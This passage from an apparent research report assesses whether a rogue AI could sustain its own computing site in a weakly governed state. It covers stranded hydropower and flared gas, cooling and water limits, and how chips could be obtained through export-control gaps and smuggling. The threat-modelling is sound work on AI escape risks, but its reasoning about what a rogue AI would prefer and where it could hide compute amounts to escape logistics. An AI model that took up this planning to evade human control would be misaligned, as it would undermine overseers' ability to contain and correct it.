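A dam supplies less power on average than its capacity, because the river limits how long the turbines can run. Ethiopia expects the new dam to produce 15,760 GWh in an average year, which works out to an average of 1,800 MW, or 35% of its capacity.

### Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines

Bitcoin miners earn new bitcoins by running specialized machines that repeat one simple calculation trillions of times a second. These machines can't run AI models, but a mine, like an AI site, needs a large power supply. In 2022, Ethiopia began to allow mining, which it officially calls "data mining", but kept its ban on cryptocurrency trading. *Ethiopia Energy Intensive Tech opportunities*, a guide from the US International Trade Administration, lists three state bodies that must approve a mine. One permits the import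 of the machines, another sells the power and the third licenses the investment.

Foreigners brought most of the machines and money for Bitcoin mining in Ethiopia. The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* reports that 19 of the first 21 operators were foreign-owned, mostly with Chinese backing. They paid 3.14 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Habtneh (2024) put each site's needs at 10 to 100 MW, so Ethiopia has already delivered power to individual computing sites across that range.

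The business grew very fast. The state-owned power producer, Ethiopian Electric Power (EEP), earned $25 million from miners in the fiscal year that ended in July 2024 and $220 million in the next one, according to Kana Television's *Ethiopian Electric Power Earned $475.5 Million in Foreign Currency This Fiscal Year*. Four pieces of evidence indicate how much electricity the $220 million bought:

| Basis | Calculation | Energy in a year | Average power |
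|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and price | $220 million ÷ 3.14 cents per kWh | 7.0 TWh | 800 MW |
| Share of EEP's sales | 27% of 25.18 TWh | 6.8 TWh | 780 MW |
| Comparison with the new dam | 43.1% of 15,760 GWh | 6.8 TWh | 780 MW |
| Official forecast for calendar 2025 | More than 8 TWh | Over 8 TWh | Over 910 MW |

The total sales figure comes from EBC's *Ethiopia Electric Power Nets 75.4 Billion Birr in Revenue* (2025), and the comparison with the dam comes from Addis Fortune (2025). The forecast in the energy ministry's outlook is higher partly because it covers a later period and the business is growing.

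The sources disagree more about the miners' share of national supply. The 27% is almost certainly a share of sales, although Addis Fortune describes it as a share of production. 2merkato's *Ethiopian Electric Power Generates Over Birr 75 Billion in Revenue* lists it alongside shares for the distribution company (60%), industry (6%) and exports (7%), and the four add up to 100%. EEP generated 29.48 TWh that year, more than it sold, so the miners' share of production was about 23%. The ministry forecast that they would account for 30% of demand in 2025.

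It is debatable whether this energy was stranded. Most miners chose sites near major transmission lines around Addis Ababa, where the grid is strongest, rather than beside a remote dam. The power could therefore reach the capital's substations, but the local network to carry it to households was missing. The ministry called the balance between supply and demand "tight" and questioned whether exports, electrification or water pumping would be a better use of the power.

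Miners paid in dollars, which gave EEP a strong reason to sell to them anyway. The ministry reports that about a quarter of Ethiopia's generating capacity was out of service because a foreign currency shortage made spare parts hard to get. Many weakly governed states have the same shortage, so a computing site that pays in dollars would appeal to their utilities too.

### The phase-out and the drought

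Ethiopia has announced several times that it would stop the expansion. The government stopped issuing licenses in February 2024 because of concerns about the grid and the progress of existing projects. On August 7, 2025, EEP's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said the company would sign no more mining contracts and intended to end the existing ones.

Other officials soon contradicted that policy. *Ethiopia Flirts with a ‘Kazakhstan Moment’ as Bitcoin Miners Weigh Exit* (Awol, 2025) reports that a finance minister said a few weeks later that miners were still welcome if they used stranded energy. In January 2026, Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed announced that a state investment company would buy stakes in the mines. EEP had about 18 mining contracts in August 2024. By September 2026 it had 39, and 31 of those companies were fully operational, according to Capital Newspaper's *El Niño drought threatens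 Ethiopian power supply to crypto miners* (2026). EEP's revenue from computing sites, most of them mines, rose to $335.5 million in the fiscal year that ended in July 2026, which was 71% of its foreign currency earnings.

The amount of electricity this bought depends on whether a planned price rise took effect, and sources disagree. EEP planned increases of about 30% in December 2025, 24% in July 2026 and 28% in July 2027, which together would double the price to about 6.5 cents. Kana Television reports that new billing began on schedule. The mining company Sazmining (2026), which has an interest in reassuring customers, reported in March that the first increase had not happened, and Capital Newspaper still gave a price of 3.2 cents in September. At 3.2 cents, the miners would have used about 10.5 TWh, an average of 1.2 GW. If the first increase took effect on time, they used around 9 TWh,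 or 1.0 GW.

Capital Newspaper also says the mines at full capacity use nearly a third of Ethiopia's 9,752 MW of generating capacity. That would be over 3 GW, about three times the power use that the revenue implies. The newspaper has probably confused a third of the electricity produced with a third of generating capacity.

Drought then led EEP to cut the miners' electricity supply, which the phase-out had not done. Dams supply more than 90% of Ethiopia's electricity, and in August 2026 EEP warned that El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that can bring drought to East Africa, threatened the stability of the grid (Xinhua's *Ethiopia warns of potential El Nino impact on hydropower supply* (2026)). EEP had already reduced the miners' supply from 98% of the contracted amount to 75%, then 50% and finally 23%. When the miners complained, Ashebir replied that EEP would not restore supply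 "while leaving our people in the dark" (Yaregal (2026), *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*).

The flow of water into the reservoirs had fallen by only about 20%, but the miners lost three-quarters of their power. EEP supplies households and domestic industry first, so its lowest-priority customers absorb most of a shortage. It cut the miners' power even though they had provided about 35% of its revenue in the previous year. In September, EEP warned that it might end their contracts if the drought got worse.

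Abiy told parliament on November 26 that El Niño had caused less than 1% disruption, according to Capital Newspaper's *Ethiopia navigates El Niño threat with under 1% disruption, PM Abiy say* (2026). He was speaking about farming and the wider economy, so it is unclear whether the miners have their power back.

Ethiopia's government is weak in some respects but not others. Thieves brought down 43 transmission towers in the 2024/25 fiscal year, and insecurity in some regions hampers maintenance. Yet the government could cut off most of the electricity to its best-paying customers within months. Turning off a substation requires far less territorial control than protecting thousands of kilometers of line, so a weak government may still be able to cut off customers after it has lost many other abilities.

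The cuts may be weaker evidence of what would happen to a single small site. A 10 MW site would use about 1% as much electricity as Ethiopia's mines did, so an official could quietly spare it without noticeably affecting the reservoirs.

### Paraguay and the crackdowns elsewhere

Paraguay has a larger and more lasting surplus. It shares the Itaipu dam equally with Brazil, and its half has a capacity of 7,000 MW for a country of 7 million people. By the second quarter of 2026, Paraguay had 4.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to Hashrate Index's *The State of Bitcoin Mining in Paraguay (2026)* (2026). The state utility expects about $350 million from miners in 2026, at roughly 4.4 cents per kilowatt-hour (NewsBTC's *Paraguay’s Cheap Hydropower Is Drawing a New Rival for Bitcoin Miners* (2026)). That implies about 8 TWh, or an average of about 900 MW, close to Ethiopia's figure.

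Even this surplus may not stay cheap. The price was about 3 cents in 2021 and 2022, and the utility plans to let the miners' special contracts expire at the end of 2027. Some of its engineers have proposed limiting miners, AI sites and other data centers to 700 MW in total, less than the miners alone use now. An AI developer has already secured a long-term supply. Once computing companies find stranded energy, other buyers tend to arrive, and the host has a reason to raise the price.

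Miners have also operated without permission. In Paraguay, illegal miners stole electricity until the government cracked down. The government now plans to mine Bitcoin itself with the confiscated machines (DL News, *How Paraguay is using outlaw mining rigs to stack Bitcoin*). In 2021, Kazakhstan was second in the world for Bitcoin mining, but its president complained that the country saw practically no financial return, partly because many mines were unregulated (Fortune, 2021). The government later shut down thousands of machines. Iran was still raiding unlicensed mines in 2025.

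Awol describes the case of Bernardo Medina, who by 2019 was managing seven mining sites in Venezuela with a combined capacity of nearly 30 MW. The sites ran for about four more years, then lost everything in one day, according to Medina, when the authorities raided them, seized the transformers and detained staff.

These cases suggest that computing sites of a few megawatts can last for years in a country with weak institutions but are never secure. In Kazakhstan and Iran, the authorities acted when miners were collectively worsening national power shortages. A lone AI site would be less likely to provoke this, but all these governments could send police to a mine when they chose to. In a country divided between rival governments, a site would need only the protection of whoever controlled its location.

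### Gas burned at oil wells

Oil usually comes out of the ground with some natural gas. Oil companies that have no pipeline for the gas often burn it on site, which is called flaring. Modern Diplomacy's *Russia and Iran Drive Global Surge in Gas Flaring* (2026) attributes flaring to a lack of pipelines, processing plants and finance to build them. Libya and Nigeria burn large volumes even though both are short of electricity.

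Oil producers flared 167 billion cubic meters of gas in 2025, worth about $54 billion, according to the World Bank (2026). Flaring rose for the third year in a row. Nine countries accounted for 83% of the total, according to Enerdata's *Global gas flare volumes rose by 6% in 2025 to 167 bcm*. Russia, Iran and Iraq together flared about 84 billion cubic meters (Al-Monitor, 2026). That leaves about 55 billion for the other six (Venezuela, Mexico, Libya, Algeria, Nigeria and the United States), an average of about 9 billion each.

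A cubic meter of gas contains about 10.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, and generators turn roughly 33% to 38% of that into electricity. A billion cubic meters yields 3.5 to 4 TWh, or an average of 400 to 450 MW over a year. All the gas flared in 2025 could have supplied around 70 GW, more than twice what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need.

The table shows how much gas each size of site would use, and how that compares with a country that flares 9 billion cubic meters a year.

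| Site | Gas per year | Share of the country's flared gas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 2.2 to 2.5 million cubic meters | 0.03% |
| 10 MW | 22 to 25 million cubic meters | 0.3% |
| 100 MW | 220 to 250 million cubic meters | 2.6% |
| 1 GW | 2.2 to 2.5 billion cubic meters | 26% |

Flared gas is harder to use than national totals suggest, because it is spread over many wells. The world's flared gas comes from roughly 10,000 flares, which could supply about 7 MW each on average. Some flares are far larger, and one of those could power a 10 MW site. A 100 MW site would usually need pipelines to collect gas from many wells, and the gas is flared because those pipelines don't exist.

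The flow of gas is also unsteady. The gas comes up with the oil, so it dwindles as a well ages and stops if the well shuts down. In Nigeria, flaring and oil production both rose by 8% in 2025, according to The Whistler's *Nigeria, Eight Others Responsible For 83% Global Flaring*. An operator who wants constant power must either size the site for the lowest expected flow or keep another fuel in reserve.

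Raw gas from a well can damage a generator. It often contains water, heavier hydrocarbons that make engines misfire, and hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous and corrodes metal. Standard equipment can remove all of these, but someone has to maintain it at a remote oil field. The site would also need the oil company's cooperation, and in many of these countries the state owns that company. Because satellites routinely measure flares, outsiders might notice if a large one went out.

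Crusoe, an American firm founded in 2018, is the best-known company to have run computers on flared gas. It put containers of Bitcoin machines next to oil wells, but sold that business in 2025 to concentrate on AI. Despite its experience with flared gas, it built OpenAI's site in Abilene as a single campus with a far bigger and steadier power supply. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reported in April that the large mining companies were on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year.

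### Cheap power and expensive chips

Bitcoin mining suits stranded energy unusually well. Each machine works independently, so a power cut stops mining only while it lasts. The machines need very little data from outside, and many run in simple sheds with fans. AI agents can also stop and restart, though they lose some unfinished work. Training loses more, because all the chips have to return to the last saved version of the model.

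Bitcoin mines and AI sites differ most in the price of their hardware. BitFuFu, a mining company listed in New York, has about 13,700 machines at an 80 MW site in Ethiopia. After several years of depreciation, their book value is $1.74 million, according to Capital Newspaper's *BitFuFu evaluates terminating $4.1M Ethiopian bitcoin mining deal amid power dispute* (2026). Machines of that type draw a little over 3 kilowatts each, so the hardware is worth about $40,000 per megawatt. A year of electricity at 3.14 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $275,000 per megawatt, about seven times as much. At Abilene's prices, an AI site with new chips costs about $30 million per megawatt, and a year of the same electricity costs less than 1% of that.

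A cryptocurrency miner looks for the cheapest power and accepts interruptions, while the owner of new AI chips will pay more for reliable power. If an AI site lasts five years, it costs about $685 per megawatt for each hour of that period. Running it for an hour costs $31 per megawatt on Ethiopian hydropower and about $250 on diesel. When the hydropower fails, burning diesel is therefore cheaper than leaving the chips idle.

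Paying Ethiopia's electricity price instead of Kenya's industrial price would save about $1 million per megawatt a year, but two months of idle time would cancel the saving. Large customers in Ethiopia normally lose power 39 times a month, for a total of 21 hours, two and a half times the total for the average Kenyan customer. At $685 per idle hour, these outages would waste over $170,000 per megawatt a year, more than half the cost of the electricity.

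With older chips, waiting for the power to return could be cheaper than burning diesel, provided the site cost less than about $11 million per megawatt. Such a site could use stranded energy much as a Bitcoin mine does. A rogue AI might still not want to wait, because it would care about what the chips could do for it during a conflict and might be unable to replace them at any price.

A long shortage would hurt a hydropowered site more than frequent short outages would. With new chips and 25,000-token contexts, a 10 MW site that received 23% of its power could run about 48,000 agents instead of 210,000. A 100 MW site with the same shortage would need two and a half to three and a half years to repeat the largest training run of 2026, instead of seven to ten months. Diesel could make up the difference, but the 10 MW site would burn about 46,000 liters a day, costing $17 million a year. It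 would need four tankers every three days, which would leave it nearly as exposed to a blockade as a site with no hydropower.

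## Cooling and water in hot countries

A 10 MW site has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat, day and night. If it can't, the chips slow down and then shut off to prevent damage. Many weakly governed states are hot, and some are short of the water that data centers have often used for cheap cooling.

### How heat gets from a chip to the outdoors

In an air-cooled data center, fans blow cool air over metal fins attached to the chips. This works for most servers built around H100s and H200s, but not for the newest racks. Nvidia says that data centers once ran at about 20 kilowatts per rack and now support more than 135. To cool racks that dense with air alone, the air would have to be below freezing or move at almost the speed of a gale. The newest racks therefore need liquid cooling, which carries the heat to one or more of three kinds of equipment outside the building:

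- **Evaporative cooling towers** wet the warm pipes and blow air over them. In dry air, evaporation can cool the liquid well below the outdoor temperature. In humid air it works less well.
- **Chillers** are large refrigerators. They work in almost any climate but use a lot of electricity.
- **Dry coolers** are large radiators with fans. They use no water, but they can't make the liquid cooler than the outdoor air.

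Dry coolers are useful in a hot country only if the chips tolerate warm coolant. According to the equipment maker Vertiv, industry engineers agreed in 2023 on 30°C as the lowest coolant temperature to design for. Dry coolers can't cool the liquid to that temperature on a hot afternoon. Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says the company's Rubin chips accept coolant at up to 45°C, which leaves the chips at about 55°C.

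*AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities to find how warm the coolant must be for a site to run without chillers at least 99.5% of the year. Every city except Abu Dhabi could do so with coolant at 33°C using evaporation or 49°C using dry coolers, and Abu Dhabi needed one degree more in each case. At Rubin's limit of 45°C, dry coolers alone would be enough on 77% of the world's land. The simulation used typical weather, so it leaves out the worst heat waves.

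Older chips are harder to cool in hot places. The usual guideline for air entering a server is 18°C to 27°C, so an air-cooled site in a hot country needs chillers for much of the year. Liquid-cooled racks from before Rubin need two cooling systems, because air still cools some of their parts. A weakly governed state with second-hand chips would therefore miss most of the benefit of warm coolant, although air-cooled servers can use the kind of chillers that large hotels and hospitals already have.

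### How much water evaporation takes

Each kilogram of water that evaporates absorbs about 2.4 megajoules of heat. One megawatt of heat is 86,400 megajoules a day, enough to evaporate 36,000 kilograms of water, or 36 cubic meters. The table compares this with the needs of a town where each person uses 50 liters a day, a modest supply.

| Site | Water evaporated per day | People who could live on it | 35,000-liter tankers per day |
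|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 36 cubic meters | 720 | 1 |
| 10 MW | 360 cubic meters | 7,200 | 10 |
| 100 MW | 3,600 cubic meters | 72,000 | 100 |
| 1 GW | 36,000 cubic meters | 720,000 | 1,000 |

Actual use in Singapore is close to this. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* reports that its data centers there used 338,845 megawatt-hours of electricity and 423 million liters of water in a year. That is about 30 cubic meters of water a day per megawatt. Almost all of the water was non-potable.

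Even American towns can struggle to supply a large data center with water. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wisconsin town with less than 7,600 cubic meters a day to spare, and a 100 MW site would have taken about half of that. In Newton County, Georgia, a data center asked for about 22,700 cubic meters a day, and a water official replied, "we just don't have the water." Many towns in weakly governed states already ration water, and residents would notice if a data center took a large share.

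A site could draw water from its own well or a river instead of the town's supply. Han and colleagues find that American data centers rarely do this, partly because they need environmental reviews and water rights, but a weakly governed state might not enforce such rules. A 1 GW site would evaporate about 0.4 cubic meters of water a second, which is trivial for a large river. The Blue Nile carries well over 1,000 on average. A site next to a hydropower dam would also have plenty of water.

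On a dry coast, the operator could desalinate seawater. This takes about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so supplying the cooling towers would use less than 1% of the site's electricity. The operator would also have to import and maintain the desalination plant. Trucking water in is practical only at the smallest sites, because evaporative cooling at a diesel-powered site uses six times as much water as the generators use fuel.

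### What dry cooling costs

Dry cooling removes the water problem but usually takes more electricity. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* quotes a statement that evaporative cooling at new campuses in Louisiana cuts peak summer electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the same range, but only for the power used in cooling. If the saving applies to the whole site, a site that needs 100 MW with evaporative cooling would need 133 to 154 MW with dry cooling. If it applies only to cooling, and cooling takes 10 of those 100 MW, the site would need 103 to 105 MW.

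*Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) describes dry cooling as most attractive when PUE stays at or below 1.5, compared with 1.2 for efficient evaporative cooling. Above 1.5, the water used and carbon emitted to generate the extra electricity start to cancel the benefit. A rogue AI would care more about lost computing. If a site's power supply is fixed, raising PUE from 1.2 to 1.5 cuts the number of chips it can run by 20%.

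The penalty may disappear with liquid-cooled chips. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 76% of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature, because the pumps that spray the water use power all the time. But PUE doesn't capture the extra power that chips draw as they get hotter, so the coolant temperature with the lowest PUE may not be the one that minimizes total power use. In Hong Kong, an evaporatively cooled site would use the least power with 31°C coolant.

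The main difficulty is cooling on the hottest days. Suppose a site's dry coolers are just large enough to supply coolant at 45°C when the air is 35°C. At 40°C, the gap between coolant and air is half as wide, so they can remove only about half the heat, and at 45°C they can't remove any. The operator could install more dry coolers, add chillers, or spray the coolers with water for a few hours. A rogue AI could also switch off some of its chips for the afternoon, which a cloud company with paying customers would struggle to do.

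### Results from the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia

Companies already run large data centers in very hot places. The 2026 *Sustainability Fact Sheets* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, give figures for the UAE, Bahrain, India, Indonesia and Singapore. For comparison, Amazon reports a worldwide average PUE of 1.14.

| AWS location | PUE in 2025 | Extra power compared with AWS's average | Water per kWh of computing |
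|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1.25 | 10% | Not given |
| Jakarta | 1.29 | 13% | 2.85 liters |
| Singapore | 1.30 | 14% | 1.57 liters |
| Bahrain | 1.33 | 17% | Not given |
| Mumbai | 1.40 | 23% | Not given |
| Hyderabad | 1.43 | 25% | Not given |

Climate explains only part of this. The UAE is hotter than Mumbai but has a much lower PUE, and its PUE fell from 1.36 over two years. Jakarta and Singapore have similar climates, yet AWS uses almost twice as much water per unit of computing in Jakarta. The gap between Microsoft's sites in the two cities is even wider. A site's design and how fully it is used seem to matter at least as much as climate.

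These sites mostly do ordinary cloud computing and have skilled operators, so a badly run site would probably do worse. Even so, the extra power is affordable. A site that needs 10 MW at AWS's average efficiency would need about 12.5 MW at Hyderabad's. If the extra power came from diesel, the fuel would cost about $5.5 million a year, less than 2% of the cost of building the site with new chips.

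Lee Poh Seng, a cooling expert at the National University of Singapore, says in Ang (2026), *Southeast Asia could become a booming AI market*, that humidity also increases condensation and corrosion and makes equipment less reliable. But Singapore has over 1.4 GW of data centers, according to TechRadar's *No wonder there's a bubble*, and Ang describes a 500 MW campus in West Java. ITPro's *Most data centers are built in unsuitable climates* reports that 600 data centers are in places with an average annual temperature above 27°C, including all of Nigeria's.

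### When cooling fails

Hot weather can shut down a data center. On July 19, 2022, when Britain passed 40°C for the first time, cooling systems failed at London sites used by Google and Oracle. IT Brew (2022) reports that some of Google's disruptions lasted more than 36 hours. The London equipment was built for a milder climate than Abu Dhabi's, where designers expect such temperatures every summer.

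Other failures had little to do with the weather. In October 2023, two Singapore banks could not complete about 2.5 million transactions after the cooling failed at a data center (Mothership, 2023). NTU's *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep* traces the failure to a contractor's error that closed valves in the chilled-water system.

A failure in the Netherlands in July 2026 is more worrying for a site on a weak grid. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a 3-millisecond voltage drop knocked out a controller in the cooling system. The water pumps then failed to restart, and the chillers shut down although they still had power. Construction work had disabled the backup cooling. The hall reached 44°C in about two hours, and staff had to restart the pumps by hand. Services were down for almost 15 hours in total.

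Power cuts happen more than once a day on a grid like Ethiopia's, and each one could cause overheating like that in the Dutch hall. Batteries that back up only the computers increase the risk, because the chips keep producing heat while the pumps are off. A dense liquid-cooled rack would overheat much faster than the Dutch hall did. The site would need backup power for its pumps and controls, and someone nearby who could restart them.

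### Heat and water in weakly governed states

Weakly governed states vary widely in heat and water supply. The temperatures below are approximate average afternoon highs in the hottest month, and a site would have to cope with days several degrees hotter.

| Place | Altitude | Hottest month | Fresh water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goma, eastern DR Congo | 1,500 m | 26°C | Plentiful, from Lake Kivu |
| Sana'a, Yemen | 2,250 m | 30°C | Very scarce, with depleted groundwater |
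| Mogadishu, Somalia | Sea level | 32°C | Scarce, but next to the sea |
| Bamako, Mali | 350 m | 39°C | Plentiful, from the Niger |
| Khartoum, Sudan | 380 m | 42°C | Plentiful, from the Nile |
| Basra, Iraq | Sea level | 46°C | A river that is often salty |

Extreme heat and a lack of water coincide in only one of these places. Sana'a has almost no water to spare, but its air is cool enough for dry coolers. They would have to be larger because the air is about a fifth thinner than at sea level. Bamako and Khartoum are too hot for dry coolers to work well in the hottest months, but both have a large river, and the hot-season air is dry enough for evaporative cooling to work very well. Highland sites are the easiest to cool. Many of Ethiopia's Bitcoin mines are around Addis Ababa, at over 2,000 meters, which helps explain why simple fans can cool them.

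Basra is the hardest case, but it also has some of the world's largest supplies of flared gas. A site there would need chillers in summer or a desalination plant. The gas might make the extra electricity cheap, but the equipment would have to run through months of heat and dust.

### Cooling at each size of site

A 1 MW site, with about six racks of new chips, is small enough to cool with ordinary commercial equipment. Supermicro (2025) sells a unit that can move 180 to 240 kilowatts of heat from the liquid coolant to the air in the room without a water connection. That is more heat than one rack produces. The building would still need strong air conditioning to move the heat outdoors.

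A 10 MW site needs cooling on the scale of a factory. Dry coolers would be enough where the air is cool or the chips tolerate warm coolant. Elsewhere, a few wells might supply the water for cooling towers. The operator would have to import pumps, fans, heat exchangers and perhaps chillers, and keep spares for all of them.

At 100 MW, cooling starts to limit where a site can go. A site cooled by evaporation would need a river, the sea or a city's water system, while one with dry coolers or chillers would need more power than it would in a cool climate. Malaysia and Indonesia show that a hot, humid climate doesn't prevent sites of this size, and the UAE's plan for 2 million H100e suggests that desert heat won't prevent a 1 GW site either. Cooling therefore doesn't rule out any of the four sizes. At 1 GW, electricity supply would limit a weakly governed state well before cooling did.

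## How AI chips could reach a weakly governed state

A weakly governed state may have its own river or gas field to generate power, but it has to import AI chips because few countries can make them, and no weakly governed state can.

### A narrow supply chain

A handful of companies design the leading AI chips, chiefly Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. The American designers don't make the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the few companies on which production depends:

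- TSMC, of Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors.
- TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory into one unit.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor.
- ASML, of the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible now and will remain so for some years, because it would have to be so large and complex. A rogue AI would therefore need chips that one of these companies had helped to make.

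Demand for those chips exceeds supply, and the largest buyers order far ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under growing strain as spending reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Small customers matter less than they did. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion two years later. A $200 million order would have been almost 2% of that revenue in 2023 and 0.2% in 2025.

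A weakly governed state would need very few chips compared with world production. If the world's stock of compute grew from 20 million to 50 million H100e in 2026, chipmakers sold an average of over 80,000 H100e a day. A 10 MW site would take about three hours of that output, and a 100 MW site a little over a day. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone added 2 million H100e in the third quarter. The state's main difficulty would be finding someone willing and legally able to sell.

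### Who needs an American license

American export rules apply to most of these chips wherever they are made, because production relies on American technology. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules since. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the current requirements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19 and formally withdrew the worldwide rule. The bureau sorts countries into lettered groups. The table simplifies the rules, which have some exceptions.

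| Destination or use | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China (group D:5) | Required |
| Two other groups that raise security concerns (D:1 and D:4) | Required |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Required, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent company and the exporter reports the sale |
| A data center anywhere that provides a lot of compute to companies from group D:5 or Macau | Required |
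| Other countries | Apparently no general requirement |

Group D:5 has long included Somalia, Sudan and DR Congo, so a large lawful site in any of them would need American approval. But the country groups are based on American foreign policy and the risk that chips will end up in China, not on how well a country is governed. Exports to Singapore, one of the world's best-governed countries, now need licenses that exports to some much weaker states apparently do not. In those weaker states, who gets the chips depends largely on how carefully the seller checks the customer.

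The requirement for data centers closes a large gap that let Chinese companies lawfully rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion that renting out computing power was not an export.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the new limit at only 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s, which is less than a 1 MW site. Sites that share work over a network count as one. The requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days. Recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

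This requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it is not designed to catch a rogue AI. It might still help, because data centers and exporters now have to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The bureau also threatens import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status under the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. A government that can't control its own officials might be unable to comply.

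Licenses for large numbers of chips have so far gone to countries with money and influence. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Each allowance is worth about 88,000 H100e, nearly enough to fill a 100 MW site. A weakly governed state could hardly promise similar security unless a foreign company ran the site.

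China has also regained some access. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review of license applications for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to one million chips. The US government's treatment of a country can evidently change within a year, so today's list is a poor guide to what a weakly governed state could buy in 2028.

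### Chips from China

A weakly governed state could turn to Huawei instead of American sellers, but Huawei has few chips to spare. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 2 million in 2026. Even then, Huawei's output would have about 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Export controls on chipmaking equipment have left Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, with an older production process, so each chip is weaker. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100.

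*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* reports a lower estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, in which the average of several forecasts for 2026 was equivalent to 390,000 H200s. This equals the same number of H100e, because the H200 and the H100 have the same processing speed. A 10 MW site would need under 3% of this output, and a 100 MW site about a quarter.

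Chinese companies would notice the loss of a quarter of Huawei's chips. They already buy smuggled Nvidia chips at well above the normal price, which suggests that Huawei can't meet demand at home. Huawei's known exports have been small. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to about 1,800 Nvidia H100s if they were 910Cs, but the minister's office soon withdrew the statement.

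China could still equip a friendly government's 10 MW site for political reasons, and an American refusal would not prevent it. The site would then depend on continued Chinese support.

### Evidence from diversion to China

Diversion means moving export-controlled chips to a user or place their license does not allow. Nearly all the evidence of diversion concerns China, which has had far more demand for restricted chips than any weakly governed state would have.

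The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's compute and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from about 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, although the controls were already in force.

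Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it took allegations from indictments and news investigations, discounted them for errors and chips that never arrived, and scaled them up for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each one probably sells, which gave 700,000. Dealers operate fairly openly because reselling the chips is legal in China. In 2024, reporters found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them.

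Both calculations depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumes that authorities and journalists have detected about 25% of diversion, but allows for 10% to 80%. It based the 25% figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two earlier estimates, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are broadly similar, but they offer little independent support because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of CNAS's method for the second calculation.

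The publicly alleged cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. In the larger case, prosecutors accuse people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 141,000 H100e. In the other, reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips amount to about 111,000 H100e. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business", according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026).

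These two cases may overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April, but PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that an indictment unsealed on December 8 accuses a Chinese executive of conspiring to divert servers on Megaspeed's behalf. Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, says the executive is now a defendant in the $2.5 billion case, which involves Megaspeed and other customers. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were in those servers, the alleged total would fall to about 171,000 H100e.

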